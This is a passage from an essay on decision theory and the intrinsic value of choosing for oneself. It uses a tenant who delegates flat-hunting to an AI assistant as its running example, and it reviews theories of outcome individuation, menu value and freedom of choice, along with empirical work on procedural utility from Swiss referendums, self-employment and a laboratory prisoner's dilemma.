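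Schwarz also rejects Broome's rule for splitting outcomes. Suppose reason does require indifference between x and y, but somebody prefers x anyway and will pay for it. Under Broome's rule, x and y must have the same utility for her, so she acts against her own utilities when she pays. Schwarz finds this a poor description of someone who is doing exactly what she should, given what she wants. Her mistake, if any, is in wanting x more than y. Schwarz's description is better for measuring the value of choosing. The tenant is willing to pay 15 euros whether or not that is wise, and we can't use a theory to explain her willingness if the theory can't represent it.

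Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" in Broome's rule can mean either that a preference coheres with the person's other aims or that the aims themselves are justified. If coherence is enough, the tenant's wish to pick her own home makes choosing it and having it chosen for her different outcomes, and the rule excludes very few distinctions. If her aims must be justified, we first need a theory of when people should care who chose, and perhaps of whether they may care more when the assistant is an AI system.

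Filipović doubts that we could apply such a theory without arguing in a circle. He changes the example so that Maurice, if he stayed at home, would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to see real ones. Whether feeling silly justifies the distinction depends on whether it makes staying at home worse, but we can hardly decide this without knowing whether Maurice is right to treat the two evenings differently. A tenant who says she would feel less at home in a flat somebody else had found raises the same difficulty.

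Mamou defends the Humean by arguing that decision theory takes for granted a description of the problem that already includes everything relevant to the person. If Maurice cares about cowardice, it belongs in the description, and his preferences are then tested for transitivity. Whether the description is a good one is a question for a separate theory. This rules out distinctions invented after the fact, but not Herb's, because he sincerely thinks the pairings are relevant. A Humean must either accept Herb's distinction or borrow a rule from that separate theory, and the rule would then serve the same purpose as Broome's justifiers. Accepting the distinction seems to me more consistent for a Humean, though it leaves her with little basis for criticizing Herb.

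### What the person actually wants

A rule can also start from the person's own attitudes. The philosopher Lara Buchak, whose classification Baccelli and Mongin follow, takes one such rule from Dreier, under which two outcomes are different if and only if the person actually prefers one of them. Dreier objects to rules like Broome's because a good reason may exist without being the person's reason. For example, somebody who always takes the second-largest slice of cake may not be doing so out of politeness.

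A tenant might pay 25 euros to choose her own flat only because she expects the assistant to pick a worse one. Including "picked by me" in the description of her outcomes would fit her behaviour but misdescribe her preferences, since she doesn't care who picks a given flat.

Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the rules Buchak lists, but they doubt that a theorist can always find out which distinctions a person draws. Asking her works in simple cases like the cake. Taken literally, the rule would also count two different flats, Park Road and Station Road, as one outcome because the tenant is indifferent between them. The rule works better as a test for when to split a single result than as a full account of what outcomes are.

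The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people prefer options for their properties. Mamou illustrates this with John, who wants to go to the cinema tonight but knows that his mother hoped to spend the evening with him and would be disappointed. Going to the cinema therefore has one property he wants and another he doesn't. This suggests that outcomes count as different when they differ in a property the person wants or dislikes.

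Baccelli and Mongin suspect that this rule will always agree with the one based on actual preferences, because the properties are the person's reasons for her preferences. I think the two can disagree, since reasons can cancel out. Suppose the tenant would pay 20 euros for the satisfaction of having found her own flat, and 20 euros to avoid blaming herself if the boiler breaks. She is then indifferent about who picks, so choosing has zero intrinsic value for her even though she cares about both the satisfaction and the blame. The rule based on preferences counts Mill Street as one outcome whoever picks it, while the rule based on properties counts it as two. The second description is more informative, because it implies that she will want to pick once the landlord guarantees the boiler.

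### Leaving the option as it is

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, also explain choices by properties, but they attach the properties to an option in a context instead of rewriting the option. Some properties, such as being a big fruit, belong to the option wherever it appears. Others, such as there being chocolate on the table, belong to the context alone. Relational properties, such as being the last fruit of its kind, depend on both.

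Let P(x, K) be all the properties that option x has in context K, and M(K) the properties that matter to the person in that context. She sees x as the bundle

x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

and she takes the option whose bundle she likes best. Her ranking of bundles stays the same from one context to the next.

Polite Pauline, a hypothetical chooser, likes big fruit but cares more about not taking the last of a kind. A basket holds two small apples and one big banana. She sees each apple as the bundle {small, polite} and the banana as {big}, and she takes an apple because she ranks any polite bundle above any that isn't. If we add a second big banana, both bananas become {big, polite}, and she takes one of them even though her ranking of bundles hasn't changed.

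Dietrich and List argue against defining the options as these bundles from the start, because a theorist doesn't know in advance what a person will notice about an option, and the person may notice different things about it on different occasions. They also think we would lose an idea we understand perfectly well, that the same slice can be the largest on one plate and the second largest on another.

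Dietrich and List's model avoids Sen's objection only because they restrict it. A theorist must propose a list of relevant properties, and they consider it bad method to include a property for every combination of options and contexts. What matters to a person can change between two contexts only if the contexts differ in some listed property. The properties also recur across contexts, unlike "apple, picked by me from S", which occurs in only one basket. "Polite" can come up at any party, so we can use Pauline's behaviour at one to predict what she will do at the next.

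The property "picked by me" can enter this model in two places. When the tenant is choosing between flats, it is true of whichever one she takes, so it is part of the context and can affect her choice only if she cares more about picking some flats than others. When she is deciding whether to use the assistant, it distinguishes the two options. If she pays 15 euros because of it, we should check whether it also affects her other choices, perhaps when she furnishes the flat. If she happily lets the assistant choose all the furniture, the theorist has probably named the wrong property.

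It is difficult to identify the right feature. In another post, Schwarz imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, but the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. Explaining her choice by the colour of the cup would yield the same prediction as explaining it by taste. In the tenant's case, "picked by me" may always go together with "picked by someone who knows how I live". To find out which of these the tenant values, somebody has to vary one without the other.

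In *Valuing Processes* (2007), the economist Martin Sandbu drops the assumption that people care only about end results and extends preferences to processes themselves. The tenant would then rank pairs of a process and a flat, such as "picked by me, Mill Street" and "picked by the assistant, Mill Street". Separating the two lets us ask whether a process is worth the same whatever it leads to. For the garden-party guest it isn't, since she minds choosing for herself only when she takes the best chair. A process also includes what would have happened if things had gone differently. This fits the mother's case, because a toss is fair only if Benjamin could have won, and we can't tell whether he could from a description of Abigail eating her treat.

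### Whether a new description explains anything

Baccelli and Mongin want a redescription to do more than remove a contradiction. They would like Property alpha, together with the fruit lover's other preferences, to imply the choice that looked paradoxical. If she obeys the condition only because it no longer applies to her, it permits her choices but doesn't explain them. Even Bossert and Suzumura's theory of norms doesn't meet this standard for the polite cake-eater. It connects her behaviour to a proper theory of choice, but a suitably revised Property alpha still holds only because her norm forbids the slice in question, so the condition doesn't apply to it.

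They also find that theorists often add a new feature where they need it and forget it elsewhere. Their main example is the Allais paradox. The first choice is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise. The economist Maurice Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the chance of 500 million in the second. Expected utility theory rules this out, because both choices depend on whether 0.11u(100) is greater than 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0), where u(x) is the utility of x million francs.

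The popular repair, which relabels the nothing in the first choice as "nothing, with regret", leaves out the regret someone would feel after taking 100 million and learning that she could have had 500 million. If one draw from an urn settles both gambles in a pair, counting regret wherever it occurs makes it the same in both choices, so it can't explain why they differ. Disappointment is a better explanation because the risky gamble pays 139 million on average in the first choice and 50 million in the second, which makes getting nothing a bigger let-down in the first. A simple theory of disappointment produces Allais's pattern, but it violates the axiom that the relabelling was meant to preserve.

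A theorist who includes "picked by me" in the description of an outcome must be equally thorough. If being picked by the tenant adds 15 euros to the value of the Mill Street flat, the theorist must also specify whether it adds anything to the Park Road flat, or to a flat the tenant picks and then hates. With these details, the theory can turn out to be wrong, which is an advantage over merely labelling the outcome.

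Redescription worked best on another paradox, Daniel Ellsberg's, which concerns bets on an urn whose mix of colours is partly unknown. Theorists described the uncertainty in more detail and left the prizes unchanged. Similarly, Sen made the preference depend on the chooser and left the description of the fruit unchanged. Schwarz is not persuaded, because he wants a theory that allows for any goal, and models of regret or politeness allow for only a few. But predicting when people will delegate requires those narrower models.

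### The tenant's flat under each test

Suppose the tenant would pay 15 euros to pick the Mill Street flat herself, even though she is certain the assistant would rent the same flat on the same terms and she gets nothing else for her money.

| Test | Is Mill Street picked by her a different outcome from Mill Street picked by the assistant? | How to understand the 15 euros |
|---|---|---|
| End results only | No | A mistake, or a sign of some hidden benefit |
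| Free relabelling | Yes, and a new one for every menu she picks from | Whatever the theorist likes |
| Broome | Only if being the one who picks is a good reason to prefer the flat | Reasonable if there is such a reason, a mistake if there isn't |
| Dreier | Yes, because she prefers one to the other | Evidence that she draws the distinction |
| Pettit | Yes, if she likes or dislikes anything about being the one who picks | What remains after her likes and dislikes offset each other |
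| Schwarz | Yes, because she cares about it | The price of something she wants, wisely or not |
| Dietrich and List | It is the same flat, but she sees it differently | A clue to what she would pay to pick other things |
| Sandbu | It is the same flat, reached by another process | What she would pay for one process over the other, given this flat |
| Baccelli and Mongin | Only if the distinction belongs to a theory that also covers her other choices | Something the theory should imply |

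## Having options versus choosing among them

A tenant who pays 15 euros to pick the Mill Street flat herself gets two things. She makes the choice, and until she signs she can still switch to Park Road or Station Road. "Freedom of choice" can mean either. Menu value is how much she values having the other flats available. Chooser value is how much she values making the choice herself from a given menu, whether because she chooses better than someone else would or because she likes being the one who chooses.

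Economists have several detailed theories of menu value. These theories mostly leave out chooser value because they assume that whoever has the menu also chooses from it.

### Keeping options open

In standard theory, a menu is worth as much as its best option. If the tenant is sure to take Mill Street, she should pay nothing to have the other two flats available. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who value a menu more than its best option.

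Suppose someone is booking a restaurant for tomorrow and thinks she is equally likely to feel like fish or meat. The dish she feels like will be worth 10 to her and the other one 4. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, and so is one that serves only meat. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because she can wait and order what she wants. In general, if she will have taste s with probability pₛ, and uₛ(x) is the value of dish x to her when she has that taste, the value of menu A is

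V(A) = the sum over all tastes s of pₛ × (the highest uₛ(x) among the dishes x in A)

She would give up as much as 3 to book the restaurant with both dishes, for the purely instrumental reason that she expects a better dinner. If she already knew she would want fish, the option of meat would have no value to her.

Kreps's theorem starts with a person's ranking of menus and derives tastes that could explain it. Suppose she never ranks a menu below a part of itself, and any dish that would improve a menu would also improve every smaller menu contained in it. Kreps proves that she then ranks menus as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. We can't tell from the ranking what those tastes are, because several collections of tastes can fit it. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) largely solved this problem by letting menus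 contain lotteries as well as sure things.

The diner can benefit from flexibility even when someone else orders for her, but how much depends on what that person knows about her tastes. If a friend can tell what she feels like eating, the menu with both dishes is still worth 10. If the friend guesses right eight times in ten, it is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, and if the friend tosses a coin, it is worth 7.

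### Removing temptation

A longer menu can also make someone worse off. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a person who decides in the morning that she would like a vegetarian lunch, but knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She may go to a vegetarian restaurant so that she can't order one. In their model the value of a menu A is

U(A) = (the highest u(x) + v(x) in A) − (the highest v(y) in A)

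Here u measures how good each meal is when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. Let the vegetarian meal have u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger u = 4 and v = 3. The vegetarian meal alone is worth 10, and the hamburger alone is worth 4 + 3 − 3 = 4. If both are on the menu, she orders the vegetarian meal, because 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 3, but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7 because resisting the hamburger takes self-control. If the hamburger's v were 8, she would give in and order it, and the menu would be worth 4 + 8 − 8 = 4.

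The model's main assumption is that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the two combined are no better than A and no worse than B. The lunch menus fit this assumption, since the combined menu's value of 7 lies between 10 and 4, but the fish and meat menus don't, because each is worth 7 alone and they are worth 10 together. A person can have both concerns, and Dekel and colleagues allow for people who want flexibility in some circumstances and commitment in others.

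*Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than a quarter of participants in a laboratory experiment by Séverine Toussaert preferred to remove tempting options from their menus.

A wish to avoid temptation is easy to confuse with a dislike of choosing. Suppose the friend orders the vegetarian meal for her at a restaurant that also serves hamburgers, and she feels no temptation when the friend decides. She gets the same lunch as if she had ordered, but she is better off by 3, so the intrinsic value of choosing is minus 3. Yet she would happily order for herself at the vegetarian restaurant. An experimenter who only saw her pay the friend to order couldn't tell whether she wanted to avoid choosing or to avoid being tempted by the hamburger.

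### Counting options

Other economists have asked which menus offer more freedom, whether or not anyone would prefer them. In *Indirect Utility Reflecting Anxiety and Flexibility of Choice*, Lahiri (2018) complains that people often treat this work as a continuation of Kreps's because the mathematics looks similar.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, propose three axioms. A ≿ B means that menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same amount.

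1. Menus with a single option all offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice: {x} ~ {y}.
2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare. If z is in neither A nor B, then A ≿ B exactly when A with z added ≿ B with z added.

Each axiom seems reasonable on its own, but together with transitivity they imply that a menu with more options always offers more freedom, and that menus with the same number of options offer equal freedom.

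The tenant's three flats show why. By the first axiom, Mill Street alone offers as much freedom as Park Road alone. Adding Station Road to both keeps them equal by the third axiom, so {Mill Street, Station Road} offers as much freedom as {Park Road, Station Road}. The same step with the other flats makes all three pairs equal. By the second axiom, {Mill Street, Park Road} offers more freedom than Mill Street alone, so every pair offers more than any single flat. Adding Station Road to both {Mill Street, Park Road} and Mill Street alone preserves their ranking, again by the third axiom. The full menu therefore offers more than {Mill Street, Station Road}, and so more than any pair. The argument holds regardless of the flats' quality, even if one is uninhabitable.

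Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the principle of counting options "naive", and critics have attacked all three axioms. Sen considers two ways of getting home from the office, walking and hopping on one leg. The first axiom implies that someone who may only hop has as much freedom as someone who may only walk, which Sen finds absurd. The second implies that someone who can already walk gains freedom when he is also allowed to hop, but Sen sees no real gain.

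The third axiom goes wrong when options are very similar. Suppose two flats on Mill Street are identical. A menu containing only one of them offers as much freedom as a menu containing only a flat on Park Road. If we add the other Mill Street flat to both menus, the axiom implies that they still offer equal freedom, even though one now contains two identical flats and the other contains two different ones.

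### Attempts to repair the count

The simplest fix is to count only options that differ enough, which solves the problem of the twin flats but not of hopping. Another is to compare menus by their best options and use the number of options to break ties. A hopeless option can then never outweigh a better one, though it can still decide between two otherwise equal menus. Lahiri breaks ties by counting only the options tied for best. He gives one rule that favors having more of these and another that favors having fewer, since people can find it hard to choose among equally good things.

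A more ambitious repair, which Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, is to ask what a reasonable person might want. An option is significant if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would prefer it to everything else on the menu. Adding a significant option should increase freedom and adding an insignificant one should leave it unchanged. Jones and Sugden showed that these two principles contradict Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom. Take a good apple and a rotten one:

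- {good, rotten} ≻ {rotten}, because the good apple is significant
- {rotten} ~ {good}, because neither menu offers a choice
- {good} ~ {good, rotten}, because nobody reasonable would want the rotten apple

By transitivity, the menu with both apples offers more freedom than itself, so at least one assumption must be dropped. Sen would drop the rule that all single-option menus offer equal freedom. Sugden objects to the principle that significant options always add freedom. If freedom matters because choosing exercises our judgment, adding an obviously better option to a difficult choice among three can make the choice less valuable by leaving nothing to think about.

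The economist James Foster, in *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010), also works with a range of preferences that a person might have. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every one of these preferences. With a single preference, this is the standard rule that only the best option matters. If the person might prefer fish or might prefer meat, {fish, meat} offers more freedom than {fish}, but we can't rank {fish} against {meat} because each is better under one of the preferences. This is close to Kreps's model, except that Kreps adds up a menu's values across the preferences, while Foster requires the comparison to hold under each one.

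Bringing in the person's actual preferences causes another problem. In *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, Nicolas Gravel studied Sen's suggestion to supplement a ranking by freedom with preferences. He found that the combined ranking is transitive only if the two criteria never conflict, meaning that the person already prefers whichever of two menus offers more freedom.

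### How people compare menus

Ferreira and colleagues asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare the health insurance plans of two imaginary patients, Mr Green and Mr Yellow. Each plan offered one to three hospitals to choose from, with percentage ratings for staff and comfort. For 15 pairs of plans, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better all things considered.

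When people judged freedom, 38 per cent gave answers that best fitted pure counting, and 68 per cent gave answers that fitted some rule based mainly on the number of options. Only 16 per cent used such a rule to decide which plan was better. The researchers also tested the standard objection by adding a terrible hospital, with ratings of 20 and 30, to a plan with two good ones. Of all participants, 55 per cent thought this increased the patient's freedom, but only 25 per cent thought it improved the plan, and 28 per cent thought it made the plan worse. Many people evidently accept that terrible options add freedom but don't think this freedom is worth having.

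Some people do value freedom of choice for its own sake. Ferreira and colleagues infer this when someone thinks the plan with more freedom is better overall even though its best hospital is no better than the other plan's. Among participants who faced at least one such conflict, 85 per cent chose the freer plan at least once. But they faced about seven conflicts on average, and a single careless answer was enough to be counted. They favoured the freer plan in 48 per cent of these conflicts, which is a more informative figure. A wish for flexibility can't easily explain a preference for adding a hospital that is worse in every respect. But participants always answered the question about freedom before judging the plans overall, and this may have led them to give freedom more weight.

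The "intrinsic value of freedom" in this survey is a kind of menu value, distinct from the intrinsic value of choosing. Mr Green and Mr Yellow each choose their own hospital in every question, so the answers can't show whether participants would mind if a doctor chose from the same list.

### Four ways to get the same flat

We can separate menu value from chooser value by comparing four situations in which the tenant ends up in the same Mill Street flat for the same rent.

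| Situation | Who picks | What the tenant can still decide to have |
|---|---|---|
| All three flats are free and she picks one | The tenant | Any of the three flats, or none |
| All three are free and the assistant signs for her | The assistant | Only Mill Street |
| Only Mill Street is free and she takes it | The tenant | Mill Street or no flat |
| All three are free and the assistant picks, but she can refuse | The assistant, subject to her veto | Mill Street or no flat |

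If only the best option matters, all four cases are equally good, because she likes Mill Street best and gets it every time. In Kreps's model, picking from all three flats is better than taking the only one free, provided she might change her mind about Mill Street before she signs. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, taking the only one free can be better, for instance if Station Road has a roof terrace that she longs for and can't afford. Counting the entries in the last column gives four options when she picks from all three flats, two when only one is free or she has a veto, and one when the assistant signs.

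The count of her options seems to show a loss when the assistant signs for her, but it would be the same if Mill Street had been the only flat in town and the council had assigned it to her, with nobody choosing between flats. As Bervoets notes, the literature defines a person's opportunity set as the options among which she will make her own choice. When the assistant chooses, a theorist must either reduce her set to the flat she is given or include all three flats because the assistant acts for her. The smaller set makes her loss a loss of options and the larger one implies that she loses nothing, so neither assigns a value to choosing the flat herself.

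We also can't assume that the value of having options and the value of being the one who chooses can simply be added together. A tenant who wants to feel that she selected her home may get little satisfaction from taking the only flat available, even though nobody else picked it for her. She needs other flats she could have taken, much as Sen's fasting man needs food he could have eaten.

The veto also creates a difficulty for a rule based only on the final options. When a tenant with a veto decides whether to refuse, she has the same two options as the tenant who found only one flat free, so the rule must treat them alike. But other people had already rented Park Road and Station Road in one case, while the assistant rejected them on her behalf in the other. She might resent the assistant for doing so, or she might be reassured that Mill Street was the best of three.

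The veto's value also depends on what happens after she refuses. If she is left without a flat, she will refuse only a flat that is worse than none. If the assistant must keep proposing flats until she accepts one, and can propose the same flat again, she can hold out for whichever she likes, so she has almost the full menu. If she may refuse once and must then accept the next proposal, she can rule out any one flat but can't guarantee getting a particular one.

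A list of flats cannot represent that last kind of power. Bervoets instead uses game forms, which specify what each person may do and what results from each combination of their actions. In a game form, the assistant's proposal and the tenant's refusal are separate moves, so we can see what each person can bring about or prevent. The game form does not specify how much the tenant cares about making the proposal herself, which is a fact about her preferences.

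## Procedural utility and the evidence from politics and work

Researchers can find out how much people care about a process by comparing groups that live with the same results but had different parts in producing them. Economists at the University of Zurich did this in the early 2000s, comparing citizens with foreigners and self-employed people with employees. Frey and colleagues introduce the idea with the example of university staff like themselves, who often resent a decision if nobody properly consulted them, even when they fully agree with it.

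### The concept and its psychology

Frey and colleagues trace procedural utility to people's sense of self. People care how they see themselves and how others see them, and they learn about both from how decisions are made. Frey and colleagues use "utility" to mean pleasure, pain or satisfaction with life, which is close to the older concept of utility that Pareto wanted economists to give up.

Well-being in this sense can differ from willingness to pay. A tenant might pay 15 euros to pick her own flat and feel no better afterwards. Another might never think of paying but enjoy her flat more because she found it herself.

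Most of the psychology comes from Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory. According to this theory, everyone has innate needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. Autonomy is feeling that one directs one's own actions, competence is feeling capable and able to affect one's surroundings, and relatedness is feeling connected to others and respected as a member of a group. A tenant who finds her own flat can satisfy her needs for autonomy and competence. If the assistant finds it but asks her opinion before signing, she gets less of both, though she may at least feel respected.

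These needs limit which processes a theorist may call good, so the concept is easier to test. If the theory is right, people should like having a vote and dislike taking orders. But the needs can conflict. A woman may let her husband choose their flat because it means a lot to him, and the theory doesn't specify how much autonomy she should give up for relatedness.

Frey and colleagues' main illustration is a study by the psychologist Allan Lind and others of arbitration in American federal courts. After a hearing, the court ordered an award, which the parties could accept or reject in favour of a trial. Some of the disputes involved as much as 800,000 dollars. People were more likely to accept a favourable award, but their decision depended much more on whether they thought the hearing had been fair. This fits procedural utility, but there is also an instrumental explanation. Someone who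 thinks a hearing was unfair has reason to expect a better result from a trial.

*Beyond Outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2004) distinguishes three sources of procedural utility. People may value an institution such as democracy for the way it reaches decisions, enjoy an activity such as gambling apart from what they win, or care how others treat them.

Procedural utility is easy to confuse with concerns about outcomes, distribution and intentions. Suppose the landlord on Mill Street turns the tenant down. She may be upset at losing the flat, which is a loss of outcome utility. She may think it unfair that the flat went to someone who already owns two, which is a concern about distribution. She may resent the landlord's intentions because she suspects he acted out of spite. Or she may object that he never let her make her case, as she might have done even if he had given her the flat. Only this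 last complaint is purely about the procedure. Benz (2005) separates the concepts in much the same way in *The Relevance of Procedural Utility for Economics*, although Frey and Stutzer count reactions to other people's intentions as a source of procedural utility.

An experiment can test whether people care about the procedure itself. In *Purely Procedural Preferences*, Miettinen, Chlass and Guth designed procedures that had the same expected outcomes or revealed the same information about other people's intentions. Participants still preferred some procedures to others, and their preferences were related to how they made moral judgments.

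Surveys rarely separate process from outcome so cleanly. In one by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, 82 per cent of respondents thought it unfair of a shop to raise the price of snow shovels on the morning after a snowstorm. Frey and colleagues interpret this as a complaint about the process. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler thought that customers felt entitled to the usual price, which is closer to a view about who should get what. When a later survey compared several ways of allocating scarce goods, 73 per cent of respondents called a price rise unfair, 57 per cent objected to letting the local authorities decide, and 24 per cent objected to first come, first served. Random allocation did worst, with 14 per cent calling it fair, although a coin toss seemed fair when the mother used it to allocate her children's treat. People's views of a procedure therefore seem to depend on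 what it allocates.

### Citizens and foreigners in Switzerland

*Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (Frey and Stutzer, 1999) found that people in parts of Switzerland with more direct democracy reported greater well-being. The reason might have been better policies, the right to take part, or both. To separate the two, Frey and Stutzer compared Swiss citizens with foreign residents, who live under the results of referendums but can't vote in them. They reasoned that if direct democracy only improved policies, it should benefit both groups equally, so any extra benefit to citizens would be procedural utility.

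Switzerland suits this comparison because its 26 cantons, or states, give their citizens different rights. Frey and Stutzer scored each canton from 1 to 6, based on how many signatures citizens need to force a vote, how long they have to collect them, and how much new public spending it takes before they can demand a referendum. Geneva scored lowest, at 1.75, and Basel-Landschaft highest, at 5.69. The data on well-being came from a study of poverty by other researchers, who asked more than 6,000 residents between 1992 and 1994 to rate their satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale.

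| Average life satisfaction | Cantons scoring below 4 | Other cantons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens | 8.18 | 8.40 | +0.23 |
| Foreigners | 7.63 | 7.60 | −0.02 |

Citizens were more satisfied where they had stronger rights, but foreigners were not. The effect was 0.25 points larger for citizens than for foreigners.

Frey and Stutzer then controlled for age, sex, health, education, marital status, employment, income, membership of associations, city living and the main language of the canton. They used an ordered probit model, which estimates how each factor shifts people towards higher or lower answers without assuming that the steps on the scale are equally large. The coefficient on participation rights was 0.097 for citizens and 0.030 for foreigners. Frey and Stutzer attribute the 0.030 to better policies and the difference of 0.067, about two thirds of the benefit to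 citizens, to procedural utility. Each extra point on the index went with a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the share of citizens who were completely satisfied with their lives, and 2.3 of those points were procedural.

The estimate of 0.067 is imprecise. It is 1.75 times its standard error, slightly below the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.14. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no procedural utility to about twice the estimate. When Frey and Stutzer also control for voter turnout, the estimate rises to 0.090 and becomes statistically significant.

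They have to assume that citizens and foreigners benefit equally from better policies. They support this by pointing out that most economic restrictions on foreigners are national, and that earlier research found no serious tyranny of the majority in Swiss referendums. But a policy can suit citizens better without discriminating against anyone. Direct democracy should bring policies closer to what voters want, and foreigners don't vote. If foreigners want more language classes and fewer farm subsidies than citizens do, citizens gain more from the policies alone.

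The cantons also differ in language. Seven of the nine with an index below 4 are mainly French- or Italian-speaking, while the 17 with a higher index are all mainly German-speaking. Frey and Stutzer control for differences in satisfaction between language regions, but not for foreigners finding it easier to settle in some regions than in others. An Italian immigrant, for example, may feel more at home in Ticino than in Zurich. If many foreigners found it easier to settle in the French- and Italian-speaking cantons, they would be relatively happier where rights are weak, and the data would show the same pattern even without procedural utility.

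If citizens valued taking part, as in Sen's explanation of why people vote, we might expect them to be happier where more of them voted. Frey and Stutzer looked at turnout in 45 national ballots and found no such relationship. Holding more cantonal votes didn't seem to make people happier either. Frey and Stutzer conclude that having the right to vote matters more than using it. That is possible, since people can value a right they seldom use, but the index may also reflect something else about these cantons. Even a reliable estimate would measure only the value of a tiny share in a collective decision, which could be very different from the value of choosing one's own flat.

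Two later studies cast doubt on the basic finding. One of them, *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008), used new data from the Swiss Household Panel and controlled carefully for language and religion. It found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction after accounting for language. If stronger rights don't make people more satisfied, there is little benefit to attribute to either the policies or the process.

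The political scientist Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo that the effect of voting rights on happiness disappears once the analysis includes people's satisfaction with democracy. On its own, this is weak evidence against procedural utility. Voting rights might make people happier by making them more satisfied with their democracy, in which case holding that satisfaction constant would hide a real effect. But Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2012), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, found very little evidence of a robust link between satisfaction with democracy and satisfaction with life, so voting rights probably don't raise happiness this way.

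### Independence and consultation at work

If people value autonomy, they should prefer working for themselves to working for a boss. Frey and colleagues describe a test of this by Frey and Benz, who used data from repeated interviews with the same people in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Self-employed people were more satisfied with their work than employees, even after Frey and Benz controlled for pay, working hours and many other features of the job. Employees of small firms were also more satisfied than employees of large ones, which fits the idea that people dislike hierarchy.

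But someone who leaves an office job to open a bakery gets more than freedom from her boss. She may find baking more interesting, or like living above the shop, and no survey records every such difference. She also faces fewer restrictions, so she gains menu value as well as chooser value. Frey and colleagues concede that being one's own boss could be called an outcome for this reason.

Self-employed people also differ from employees in ways unrelated to their jobs. Confident and cheerful people may be more likely to start a business, and those whose businesses fail often go back to being employees, so the self-employed people left in the comparison are the more successful ones. With panel data, researchers can compare the same person before and after she becomes self-employed, which rules out lasting differences in temperament. But people tend to switch when they are fed up with a job or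 have a promising idea, so a rise in satisfaction may not come from independence.

The benefit may also be confined to work. In Frey and Stutzer's Swiss data, self-employed people were only 1.9 percentage points more likely than comparable employees to be completely satisfied with their lives, a difference that was not statistically significant. Unemployed people were 20 percentage points less likely than employees to be completely satisfied.

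Employees can have a say without becoming independent. In *Do Workers Enjoy Procedural Utility?*, Benz and Stutzer studied how satisfied British workers were with their pay. Workers whose employers involved them in discussions about pay were more satisfied, and the difference was about as large for people on high wages as for people on low wages. If a fair procedure mainly consoled people for a bad result, the difference should have been larger for people on low wages. However, a fair procedure can also make a bad result more painful, because people can no longer blame it on the boss, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Employers who consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways, which could explain some of the higher satisfaction.

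### What satisfaction scores can measure

Satisfaction scores are useful where people have no opportunity to pay for a process. Nobody sells referendum rights, for instance, so there is no price from which to infer their value. The scores can also reflect benefits that people didn't foresee. Frey and Stutzer cite evidence that the scores are meaningful. People who report being happy smile more in company, their friends and spouses describe them as happy, and they are less likely to commit suicide.

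But a score for someone's whole life is a crude measure of what a particular kind of choice is worth to her. It also reflects her health, marriage and job, and people who speak different languages may understand the question differently. Like willingness to pay, the score mixes the value of a process with the value of its results.

Converting satisfaction into money is also risky. Frey and Stutzer calculate that the procedural utility gained by moving from Geneva's level of participation rights to Basel-Landschaft's would alone make a citizen about 9 percentage points more likely to be completely satisfied. People with household incomes above 5,000 francs a month, adjusted for household size, were only 6.5 points more likely to be completely satisfied than people with less than 2,000. Taken literally, these figures imply that a citizen would give up more than 3,000 francs a month to keep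 the stronger participation rights, which is hard to believe. In the same data, people with between 4,000 and 5,000 francs were happier than people with more than 5,000, so the survey is a poor guide to what money is worth to people.

### Choosing a rule or having it imposed

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, studied the effect of a vote in a laboratory experiment that randomized whether the vote counted. They had 276 Brown University students play a game in groups of four. In each round, the computer paired the students within each group, and each student chose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned 10 and the defector 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each student earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both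 earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

After ten rounds, the students voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the defector's points from 60 to 48. With the fine, a student does best by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. The computer then decided at random whether to count a group's votes. If it counted them, the majority won, and the computer broke any ties. Otherwise, the computer chose at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether there would be a fine and whether their votes had decided it.

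In the next round, 72 per cent of students cooperated under a fine that their group had chosen, compared with 50 per cent under a fine that the computer had imposed. Some of this difference is due to selection. Groups that choose a fine contain more people who voted for it, and these people cooperate more anyway. Because everyone had voted, Dal Bó and colleagues could remove this effect by comparing students who had voted the same way:

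| Student's own vote | Cooperation when the group chose the fine | Cooperation when the computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

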